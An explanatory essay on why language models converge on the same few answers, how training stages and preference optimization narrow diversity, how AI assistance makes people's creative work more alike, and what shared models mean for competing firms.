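A model may keep giving the same few ideas because of the text it learned from, because it learned from another model's answers, or because people rated some answers above others. These causes arise at different stages of training. A base model has only been pretrained, so it can continue a text but has not learned to answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning, preference training on people's comparisons of answers, and often reinforcement learning. Researchers mostly test the causes on open models whose developers publish a version from each stage.

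### Overlapping training data

Developers train on much the same public web, so their models could tend to give the same answers even before post-training. To test this, Fortier and colleagues gave base models from three families a sentence to finish, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions varied widely, and one compared time to a rubber band. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might, 87% of Llama 3.1's metaphors compared time to a river, while 85% of OLMo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's compared it to a thief. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

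Parikh found that base models often favour the same answers as assistants. For each category, such as trees, Parikh took the handful of answers most common among the 105 assistants and checked which one a base model assigned the highest probability, without having it generate text. This matched the assistants' top answer in 56% to 68% of the categories, depending on the model, compared with 17% by chance.

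Word frequency does not explain these favourites. The assistants' top answer was the category's most common word in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but made up only 4 of 828 answers for vegetables. Shared text probably matters, but nobody has yet shown what in it produces a particular favourite.

### Training on other models' answers

Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by another model, the teacher. Models trained on the same teacher's answers may pick up the same habits. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The Think version learned from 2.3 million worked answers by two teachers. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued with examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero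 versions skipped fine-tuning and preference training. For each version, the researchers measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Lost in fine-tuning | Change in preference training | Change in reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 62% | −4 points | +4 points | 38% of the base model's |
| Instruct | 38% | −23 points | −5 points | 34% |
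| RL-Zero | No fine-tuning | None | −7 points | 93% |

Fine-tuning on examples from two teachers removed most of the diversity, and fine-tuning on broader sources brought some of it back. But the two finished assistants were about equally repetitive, so the choice of sources affected when diversity disappeared more than how much remained. The two sets of examples also differed in other ways, such as whether they included the teacher's reasoning.

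Parikh traced one shared answer, "serendipity", through the training stages of a larger OLMo model. The base model never chose it in 199 attempts when asked to pick a word. After fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%, and later stages reduced it to 2%. The word appeared in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, and a simulated random-word tool in those examples returned it more often than any other word. Smaller models never produced it in 50 attempts, so the tool may not be the cause.

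### Training on people's preferences

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and the developer turns their choices into a score, the reward. Training then makes high-reward answers likelier, while a penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original probabilities. It looks for the probabilities π that maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much π differs from it. A larger β penalizes this difference more. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1.

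Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worked out in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that when people disagree, the multiplier becomes the share of people who prefer the answer, raised to the power 1/β. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100.

Suppose Birch asks for a product plan, and the original model proposes a self-ordering door seal, a self-cleaning coil and a quieter compressor equally often. All three would earn the same profit. Of the raters, 40% choose the seal and 30% choose each of the others.

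| Strength of the penalty | Seal | Coil | Compressor | Chance that two customers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33% |
| β = 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 34% |
| β = 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 81% |
| β = 0.05 | 99.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99% |

The seal's small lead, a ratio of 4 to 3, grows to nearly 18 to 1 when β is 0.1. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such a lead could come from raters, who systematically favour familiar text even when a less familiar answer is just as good.

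Without the penalty, the best solution puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains. With it, any answer the original model could give keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the usual name for this narrowing of answers. But that probability can be very small: in the example, with β at 0.01, the coil's is about one in three trillion.

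The penalty also preserves any imbalance in the original model. If that model proposed the seal 50% of the time, the coil 30% and the compressor 20%, and raters liked all three equally, training would leave those percentages unchanged. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself favours a narrow range of answers under common settings, so a better training algorithm would only reach the same narrow result more accurately.

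Researchers disagree about why the answers are alike. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the penalty, because a single setting controls both how close the model stays to the original and how varied its answers are. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. In both accounts, a penalty strong enough to keep answers varied also limits what the model learns from the reward.

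### Do base models already converge?

The mathematics applies to preference training, but most of the measured loss of diversity comes earlier. Fortier and colleagues found that after fine-tuning alone, four open models' answers to most open-ended questions already had an average similarity above 0.7, and later stages added little. Parikh also found that the largest shift towards the common answers came at fine-tuning, in all three model series with published intermediate versions. Preference training had a large effect in the Instruct version of OLMo, whose answers still had some diversity before that stage.

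Fortier and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly reveals favourites from pretraining. In one test, they fine-tuned a base model on 30 example metaphors, none about the five topics they later asked about. A favourite image still emerged for four of the five topics.

Karouzos and colleagues argue that post-training data narrows the range of answers. By their measure, 16 answers from the base model contained about 3.4 distinct meanings, compared with about 1.8 for the finished assistants.

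The two groups measured different things. A base model can produce a wide range of text and still have a strong favourite when prompted to answer like an assistant. Parikh's results fit this reading. In the larger OLMo model, the assistants' top answer ranked first in 68% of categories both before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning raised that answer's probability relative to the other leading answers from 44% to 58%. Post-training also affects which answer becomes the favourite, since "serendipity" appeared only after fine-tuning, and Fortier and colleagues saw some favourite metaphors change between stages.

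A firm could not simply switch to a base model to avoid similar answers, because the finished OLMo assistants beat the base model in more than 97% of story comparisons. The RL-Zero versions, which kept most of the diversity, only tied with the base model on stories. They also solved 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, against 93% for the Think version. On some tasks, much of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers.

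### What a customer can change

Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities of the next token, so unlikely tokens come up more often. Slocum and colleagues asked a preference-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, and it kept naming her Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied more, but one story broke down into non-words and fragments of code. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that answers stayed similar in meaning even at high temperatures. Parikh found that 47 of the 105 models ignored a request to change the temperature, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5.

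Parikh compared 25 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and 22 gave less conventional one-word answers with it off. But when Karouzos and colleagues suppressed reasoning in OLMo's Think version, they recovered almost none of the lost diversity, and accuracy on school maths problems fell by 18%.

When a model writes a list of ideas, it can see its earlier ones and avoid repeating them. *Verbalized Sampling* asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did.

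*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with its own, which uses randomness from outside the model. For a product plan, the model would first list the decisions to make, such as which fault to address and how customers will pay. It would then list options for the first decision, and a random number generator would pick one. The process would repeat for each later decision, with options that depend on the earlier picks, and the model would then write a plan that fits them all.

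The outside generator is used because models are bad at making random choices. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites work showing that models can describe a set of probabilities correctly and still give nearly the same answer every time they draw from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), one model gave the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 draws, far from the mixture it was supposed to produce.

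Geng and colleagues counted only answers that scored at least 95% of the average quality of direct answers, so that nonsense did not count as variety. With 256 answers per question from Claude Opus 4.8, their method's answers were 7.1 times as diverse as those from asking directly. The table shows how many answers their method needed to cover as many distinct ideas as 256 answers from each of the other methods.

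| Other method, 256 answers | Answers needed with outside chance |
|---|---|
| Ask for a list | About 55 |
| Ask the model to answer as a randomly chosen persona | About 23 |
| Ask for ideas with stated probabilities | About 12 |
| Put a random string of characters in the prompt | About 7 |

Geng and colleagues found that plain lists did better than stated probabilities, contrary to *Verbalized Sampling*. They suspect this is because they tuned the length of the lists and collected far more answers. Their own method needs several extra steps for every answer, which makes it slower and more expensive.

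**Asking for originality.** *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts on five models, using design tasks such as an irrigation system. Short instructions to go beyond the obvious and include wild ideas raised novelty more than most prompts built on formal creativity methods. The models' ideas still resembled one another and heavily emphasized digital technology. The novelty scores measured distance from conventional ideas, so they don't show whether the novel ideas were good.

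Context, such as a firm's own data, can move a model away from its usual answers. When Fortier and colleagues changed the example metaphors in a base model's prompt to ones about nature, the model's metaphors shifted towards images such as mist and seeds. Carichon and colleagues found that adding an unexpected adjective to a design task made the ideas more novel.

Post-training can weaken this effect. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favor one side of a disagreement over values, such as individual autonomy against duty to a group, then told them to answer from the other side. Models trained for longer managed this less often, mostly because they could no longer tell which answer matched the instruction. Further training on recognizing the matching answer restored much of the ability. The researchers made the training one-sided to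 isolate the effect, and the study concerned values, so the result is only a warning about business documents. Alder should check that a plan actually uses its test report, since the model may mention the report but still propose its usual idea.

### What providers can change

Slocum and colleagues split the penalty in two, so that a developer can control variety separately from closeness to the original model. In the three-idea example, full variety would reproduce the raters' shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, and two customers would get the same idea 34% of the time instead of 81%. A middle setting worked best, because quality began to fall when variety was very high. Some disagreement among raters is also error, and a model that reproduces their shares reproduces the errors too.

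GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward for good answers that the original model rarely gave, until all the good answers are equally likely. In their tests on language and chemistry models, this increased diversity without lowering quality. Karouzos and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on answers from many different teachers.

Customers of closed models can't apply any of these methods themselves. Providers have a reason to hesitate to apply them, because most customers want one good answer and would not notice that others had received the same one.

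### When rivals use the same remedy

Asking a model for originality loses much of its value when everyone does it. When Parikh asked 44 models for a fruit, they gave four different answers, mostly apple. When asked for an unusual fruit, they gave 12, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. At those rates, two customers asking for an unusual fruit would get the same one about 31% of the time. Two customers asking for any fruit would match at least 69% of the time if apple made up 83% of the answers, as it did across all 105 models. Asking for an unusual fruit more than halves the chance of a match, but matches are still common.

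Longer lists have a similar weakness. If Alder and Birch each ask for 50 ideas, they may get many of the same 50, so whether they end up with different ideas depends on how each firm chooses. Asking the model to choose could undo the benefit of a longer list, because the Artificial Hivemind study (Jiang et al.) found that AI judges prefer the most common answers.

Mixing models or switching provider makes answers less alike only where the models favour different answers. For example, the Llama base model compared time to a river 87% of the time, and the OLMo base model compared it to a thief 85% of the time.

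| How the firms choose | Chance of the same metaphor |
|---|---|
| Both use the river model | At least 76% |
| Each picks one of the two models at random | 37% to 50% |
| One uses the river model and the other the thief model | At most 24% |

Alder therefore does better with a model that Birch doesn't use than with a mixture that Birch can copy. It also helps if Alder's model is from a different family than Birch's, since Parikh found that models from the same family share particular rare answers more often than chance would explain.

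Randomness from outside the model usually still makes firms' plans differ when they all copy the method, because each firm makes its own random picks. With five decisions and six fixed options for each, two firms would have a 1 in 7,776 chance of drawing the same complete plan, but about a 60% chance of sharing at least one choice. Picking at random also doesn't make a plan profitable. The method gives a firm more candidates, which its own engineers must judge.

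Private data is the one input a rival cannot copy by changing its prompts. Alder's report can lead the model to focus on door seals while Birch's sales figures lead it to something else, even if both firms use the same model and instructions. However, sending the report exposes it to the risks described earlier. If Birch runs its own tests and finds the same fault, private data will lead both firms to the same plan.

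## Do people who use the same model produce more similar work?

Alder's engineer would probably edit the model's first product plan before sending it to her board, dropping some suggestions, changing others and adding her own ideas. Her counterpart at Birch would probably do the same, so their finished plans could differ much more than the model's answers do. To measure how much similarity remains, researchers give people a creative task, let some of them use a model, and compare their finished work.

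### Better stories, less variety

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group of 95 wrote without AI, 100 people were offered one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and 98 were offered up to five. About 88% of those offered ideas asked for at least one. They could not copy and paste the ideas.

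Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had received help. Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher than unaided stories for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable a story was. Most of the benefit went to writers who had done poorly on a creativity test beforehand, while the best scorers gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser then used embeddings to measure how close each story came to the average of the other stories in its group. On a 100-point scale, similarity rose by 0.87 points for writers offered one idea and by 0.72 points for those offered five. These increases equal about 11% and 9% of the 8.1-point range covered by the unaided stories. The aided stories were also about 5% more similar to the model's ideas than the unaided ones, so the writers partly stuck to the plots they received.

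Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using the model, but if all of them use it, readers get a narrower choice of stories. The effect may differ in size for other work, because every request to GPT-4 used the same short prompt and the eight-sentence stories left little room for writers' own additions. Doshi and Hauser expect that the effect could be weaker in longer stories.

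### Many ideas or just one

In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) analysed the work of 33 participants, who each spent eight minutes on each of four tasks, such as making a stuffed toy more fun to play with or imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak. Participants used ChatGPT for two of the tasks, chatting with it as they liked, and Oblique Strategies for the other two. Oblique Strategies is a deck of cards by Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down".

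With ChatGPT, people's ideas had an average distance of 0.24 from the group's average idea, compared with 0.28 with the cards. Researchers often express such a gap as Cohen's d:

d = (difference between the two averages) / (standard deviation)

The gap was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.47), where the standard deviation measures how much individual results typically vary. With so few participants, the gap only just passed the usual test of statistical significance.

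The narrowing appeared only when different people's lists were compared, however. Each person's own list was about as varied with ChatGPT as with the cards, and the ChatGPT lists covered 27% more categories of idea. Anderson and colleagues suggest that users notice when their own list becomes repetitive and correct for it. "When I want more, I want different more," one participant complained. But users cannot see that a stranger has received the same suggestions. Alder's engineer could have a list of 20 varied product ideas and no way of knowing that Birch's engineer had most of them too.

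Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton business school found a much stronger effect in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*. They reanalysed experiments in which Lee and Chung had people do creative tasks with ChatGPT, with a web search or with no help. Lee and Chung had concluded that ChatGPT made ideas more creative. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced Lee and Chung's main results from the original data in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"*, with effects from d = 0.32 to d = 1.88.

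Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch studied how varied people's ideas were. In one task, each participant invented a toy that used a fan and a brick. Only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with all of the ideas from people without it, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that nine ChatGPT users, working separately, gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

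The toy result is the most extreme example. Across five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. One experiment showed no clear drop, perhaps because the task left little room for variety. The count of unique ideas also depends on group size, since some people without AI would repeat one another in a large enough group. Participants also often typed similar prompts, so the similarity did not come from the model alone.

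Anderson and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of unique ideas, probably in part because their participants submitted about eight ideas per task and could add their own to the model's. In the toy task, each person submitted one idea, which could easily be the one the model suggested most often. A firm that has to choose one refrigerator for next year is in a situation more like the toy task.

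### The average across 19 studies

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies to estimate the typical effect. The conference version of their analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts it at d = 0.334, which is small but statistically significant. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, did not explain it.

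With an effect of this size, a random AI-assisted work would be closer to the rest of its group than a random unaided work is to the rest of its own about 59% of the time, if the scores follow a bell curve. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, explains that the increase in similarity was largest when people had to solve a specific problem, such as how to improve public transport, and smaller in very open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Writing a product plan for commercial refrigerators is the first kind of task.

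Some of the studies compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and these also showed a small loss of variety. In a few others, people's ideas remained more alike in new tasks after they had stopped using the model. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat both results as tentative because few studies contributed to them. They also warn that most of the evidence concerns text and may not apply to music, for example, and that a loss of variety across people doesn't mean that each person has become less creative. The average of 0.334 is small, but it covers very different situations, so an individual firm's loss of variety could be larger.

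### Grant proposals

Participants in most of these experiments lose nothing if their idea is dull, whereas scientists' jobs can depend on a grant proposal. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, obtained all of the roughly 5,700 proposals that two large American universities had submitted to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) for projects starting between 2021 and 2025. The proposals were confidential and included rejected ones, which outsiders rarely see. The researchers also used the public summaries of about 131,000 grants that the two agencies had awarded. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026.

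Nobody had recorded which scientists used AI, so Qian and colleagues estimated it from the wording of each abstract. They took abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and write it out again, and noted which words became more or less common. They then treated new abstracts as a mixture of the two kinds of writing:

share of sentences with a word = (1 − α) × share in human text + α × share in AI-rewritten text

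Here α is the share of sentences that a model has written or altered. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of rewritten ones. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in some new abstracts, α is 25%. The real calculation combines many words and picks the α that fits them best.

The estimates rose sharply from 2023. Individual abstracts fell into two groups, one with α near zero and the other with α around 10% to 15%. An α of 10% to 15% is only one or two sentences in a ten-sentence abstract, so the estimate for any single proposal is rough. Averages over thousands of proposals are more reliable.

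The researchers measured originality as the average embedding distance between each abstract and everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked each year's abstracts from least to most distinctive. They also compared proposals by the same scientist, so that differences between cautious and adventurous scientists would not distort the result.

| Change from low to high AI use | NIH | NSF |
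|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | About 4 percentile points lower | About 5 percentile points lower |
| Chance of winning the grant | About 4 percentage points higher | No clear difference |
| Papers published from the grant | About 5% more | No clear difference |
| Highly cited papers | No clear difference | No clear difference |

A quarter of the abstracts fall below "low" and three quarters fall below "high". Qian has suggested that NIH reviewers may prefer safe projects that reliably yield several papers, and that AI helps scientists write proposals of that kind. The difference between the agencies also held within biomedical research, the largest field that both fund, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026). The proposals' subjects therefore do not seem to explain it.

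The results match Doshi and Hauser's, at least at the NIH, where scientists who used more AI did better individually and proposed less distinctive work. But Qian and colleagues observed scientists who chose for themselves how much AI to use. Scientists might use it more for routine proposals than for ambitious ones, in which case choosing a conventional project would have led to more AI use, rather than the reverse.

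The study also measured how close each proposal was to past grants, not how close the AI-assisted proposals were to one another. Proposals that become more like the previous year's grants probably also become more like each other, but they could resemble those grants in different ways. Wording may account for some of the shift, because by 2024 the past grants included AI-assisted text, and shared phrases would have made the abstracts more similar even if the projects differed. The study could also have missed some of AI's influence, because a scientist who took her idea from a chatbot and wrote the abstract herself would have counted as working without AI.

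Moon, Kushlev and colleagues proposed in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* that models make people's wording more varied while their ideas grow more alike, and tested this on the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants. If they are right, a measure that responds mainly to wording would miss some of the convergence.

### People also copy one another

In most of the experiments, the people without AI worked alone and saw nobody else's ideas. Refrigerator engineers at competing firms, however, read the same trade magazines, visit the same fairs and take apart each other's products. The volunteers' ideas may therefore have been more varied than those of real firms without AI, in which case the experiments would exaggerate how much AI reduces variety.

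*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 844 volunteers gave 3,414 answers. They saw some example ideas and then suggested a creative use for an object such as a tire. Some groups saw only human examples, and others saw a few or many ideas from ChatGPT mixed in. The human examples were the latest answers from earlier participants in the same group, so ideas could pass from person to person.

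In the human-only groups, ideas became more alike as the experiment went on. In groups that saw many AI ideas, variety held roughly steady. By the end, two ideas from a group with many AI examples were less alike than two from a human-only group about 63% to 65% of the time. Individual ideas were no more creative, and the researchers conclude that AI made the ideas "different, not better." They think the AI ideas partly reset the group whenever it began to settle on a theme.

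This is the best evidence against a simple rule that AI makes people's work more alike, but the participants only glanced at ideas that the researchers had generated in advance. They could not ask the model to do the task for them. The task, finding uses for a tire, was also the kind of open exercise in which de Rooij and Biskjaer found weaker effects.

Imitation among people cannot easily explain the evidence from outside the laboratory, either. Scientists read each other's successful proposals, and essay writers and artists borrowed from one another, both before and after AI tools arrived. But the AI-assisted proposals and the later essays and artworks were more uniform. Imitation probably makes the laboratory estimates too high, but by how much is unknown.

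### Novelty from recombination

Some researchers accept that AI makes work more alike but argue that this could eventually produce more novelty. *The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) starts from the view that most innovation combines existing things in new ways. Specialists find this hard because each field has its own vocabulary and habits. If models put everyone's work into a standard form, an idea from one field becomes easier to understand and use in another. Ghafouri gives the example of an architect in Seoul who can borrow a support system from a design made in Berlin because both designs follow the same conventions.

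Ghafouri therefore expects variety to fall at first and later recover as people combine ideas across fields. The recovery would come only if people selected from and reworked the model's output instead of accepting it as finished. The theory's predictions are testable, but Ghafouri does not test them in the paper.

Some experimental results fit the first half of the argument. The ChatGPT users in Anderson and colleagues' study drew on more categories of idea than when they used the cards. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) describes a story-writing experiment in which each story mixed more genres when the AI did more of the creative work. The evidence for the payoff is weaker so far. NIH grants with more AI use led to more papers but not to a larger number of highly cited ones, though important work may need more time to gather citations than the two or three years the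 study could follow.

Even if Ghafouri is right, rivals may gain little from recombining ideas across fields. Suppose Alder learns from a model how hospitals monitor the seals on sterile cabinets and adapts the method to refrigerators. The combination is new to the industry, but Birch can get it by asking the same model a similar question. Recombination could increase variety across the economy while competitors in one industry still grow more alike.

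### Thinking first, then asking

People might keep their own ideas if they think before consulting the model. The evidence for this is fairly good but not entirely consistent.

In *Timing Matters* (2025), 60 participants used a model either from the start or only after thinking on their own. Those who thought first produced ideas less similar to the model's (d = 0.747). They also tended to write more supporting ideas, about 5.6 against 3.9 on average, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. But the variety of the participants' ideas did not differ significantly between the two groups.

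About two thirds of the 33 participants in Anderson and colleagues' study wrote down some of their own ideas before using ChatGPT, and their ideas were just as uniform as those of participants who used it from the start. This comparison is weak because the sample was small and participants chose their own approach.

A larger difference may come from what people ask the model to do. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compared creative metaphors written by native and non-native speakers of English, who worked without AI, got ideas from it, or used it to refine their own ideas. Without AI, the non-native speakers produced a more varied pool than the native speakers, and the most varied pools came from people who thought in their first language. When the AI supplied the ideas, variety fell for everyone and the non-native speakers' advantage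 was no longer detectable. When people used the AI to refine their own ideas, both the variety and the advantage remained.

In the genre experiment, stories written with AI were no more alike than those written without it, as long as people helped find the idea and outline the plot. Similarly, in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), where people could prompt and edit freely, those who stuck closely to the AI's drafts produced less varied stories.

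This suggests that Alder's engineer should write down what the door-seal tests imply before she consults the model, and then ask it to find weaknesses in her plan.

Another approach changes the model's suggestions instead of the writer's habits. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) adapted Doshi and Hauser's experiment by drawing story ideas from ten different AI characters. It concluded that this can reduce the sameness, though it collected only 97 stories. But personas do not seem to be a substitute for varied people. When the metaphor study used personas built from its real participants' backgrounds to simulate the whole group, every simulated group was less varied than every human one.

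### Old models and new ones

Most of the well-known experiments used models that providers have long since replaced.

| Study | Model | What people made | Effect of AI on variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | GPT-4 | One short story each | Stories more alike, by 9% to 11% of the unaided range |
| Anderson and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Lists of ideas | Ideas more alike across people, d = 0.47 |
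| Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | One idea each | Less variety in 37 of 45 comparisons |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | One use for an object per round | More variety when people saw many AI ideas |

GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still much less varied than people's, according to Axios' *Study* (2025). That is an improvement between only two models, and the comparisons described earlier do not show steady improvement since.

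The July 2026 metaphor experiment supports the older finding that variety falls when the AI supplies the ideas. The grant study covers proposals for projects starting as late as 2025, so it reflects the tools scientists were using by then. However, its detector was trained on GPT-3.5's writing and may miss text from newer models that write differently. No one appears to have repeated the fan-and-brick task with a current model.

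People also use models differently now. Doshi and Hauser's writers got a fixed prompt behind a button, whereas an engineer in late 2026 can give an agent her company's files and argue with it for an afternoon. That gives her more chances both to steer the result and to let the model decide. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work for testing only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) adds that researchers have rarely varied the stage at which a person contributes, or checked whether that contribution survives the AI's later work. An agent that takes over after the engineer's first instruction may do many steps of work on her idea, and could replace what was unusual about it.

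## What happens to competition when rivals rely on one model?

Alder and Birch compete on price and for customers and staff. Sharing a model can affect all three, and the company that sells them the model may also become a rival.

### An input that every rival can buy

Suppose a model saves Alder $100 in design and service costs on each refrigerator. While Birch lacks the model, Alder can keep the $100 as profit, or cut its price by $50 and win orders from Birch. Once Birch buys the same model, it can match the cut. If the two firms compete hard on price, most of the saving will go to the restaurants and shops that buy refrigerators. Neither firm can then give up the model, because its costs would be $100 higher per refrigerator than its rival's.

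Some firms will get more out of the model than others, as the very uneven spending on AI suggests. A firm that learns to use it early may stay ahead for a while, but rivals can hire its staff and copy its methods.

A lasting advantage has to come from something Birch cannot buy. Waters (2026), in *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem, Not Just the Model*, reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expects it to come from a firm's own data, workflows and institutional knowledge. *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*, in International Business Times UK, reports that he wants every firm to own a "learning loop". The firm would keep its accumulated knowledge in its own data and tests, so that it could switch general-purpose models and lose little. Microsoft sells much of the software and cloud computing that firms would use to build such a system.

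Alder's private data are its door-seal tests. Its processes determine how quickly a finding becomes a working product, and its engineers' judgement determines which of the model's proposals it rejects. Judgement may count for less when everyone has the same model. In Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, the model's ideas helped the weakest writers most and the best writers hardly at all. If product planning works the same way, a firm with mediocre engineers will catch up with a firm that has good ones. Alder would then depend more on its private data, and it would lose that advantage if rivals obtained them.

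### When a better tool makes both firms worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can do harm even when nothing goes wrong and the shared algorithm is better than what each firm had before.

In one model of hiring, two firms each want one person from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with a tool that gives every customer the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

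Here is an example with invented numbers. Three engineers would be worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to Alder or Birch. Both the recruiters and the tool make mistakes, and the chance of a particular ranking depends on how many pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order:

probability of a ranking ∝ φ^(−number of pairs in the wrong order)

A higher φ means a more accurate ranking. With φ = 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the tool, the recruiters rank the best engineer first 57% of the time and the tool 60% of the time.

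| Who uses the tool | Average value of Alder's hire | Average value of Birch's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | $124,100 | $124,100 |
| Only Alder | $128,200 | $122,700 |
| Only Birch | $122,700 | $128,200 |
| Both firms | $123,900 | $123,900 |

Alder and Birch each do better with the tool whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. When the firms use separate recruiters, Birch's list gives the best engineer a second chance if Alder's list has missed her. When they share a list, both firms miss her if the list does. She goes unhired 11.6% of the time with separate recruiters and 12.4% of the time with the shared tool, even though the tool is more accurate.

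The loss here is only about 0.2%, and both firms would gain from sharing a much better tool. If it put the best engineer first 69% of the time, their average hire would be worth $130,800. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. In one with three firms, each got an average value of 0.551 with the shared tool and 0.552 without it. In another, the combined value fell by about 4%. The effect also depends on the kind of mistakes the tool makes. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

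Later work has mostly found limits to the harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if firms choose rationally whether to adopt the common tool, the loss can only be modest. It also finds that a shared tool that averages independent estimates picks the best candidates more reliably as the number of estimates grows. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that the risk there is not grave, but it leaves open whether the same holds in other market models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that much of the damage comes from firms interviewing the same top-scoring candidates. Firms do much better if they consider whom their rivals are likely to interview.

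### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If different models made unrelated mistakes, rivals could avoid monoculture by choosing different providers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' mistakes are related, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

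| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Random choice is a weak baseline for this agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The study also predates the current models, but it suggests that a firm cannot rely on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, partly because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

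One simulation of a labour market used real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. With 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were probably poor matches for the jobs, so unfair exclusion probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

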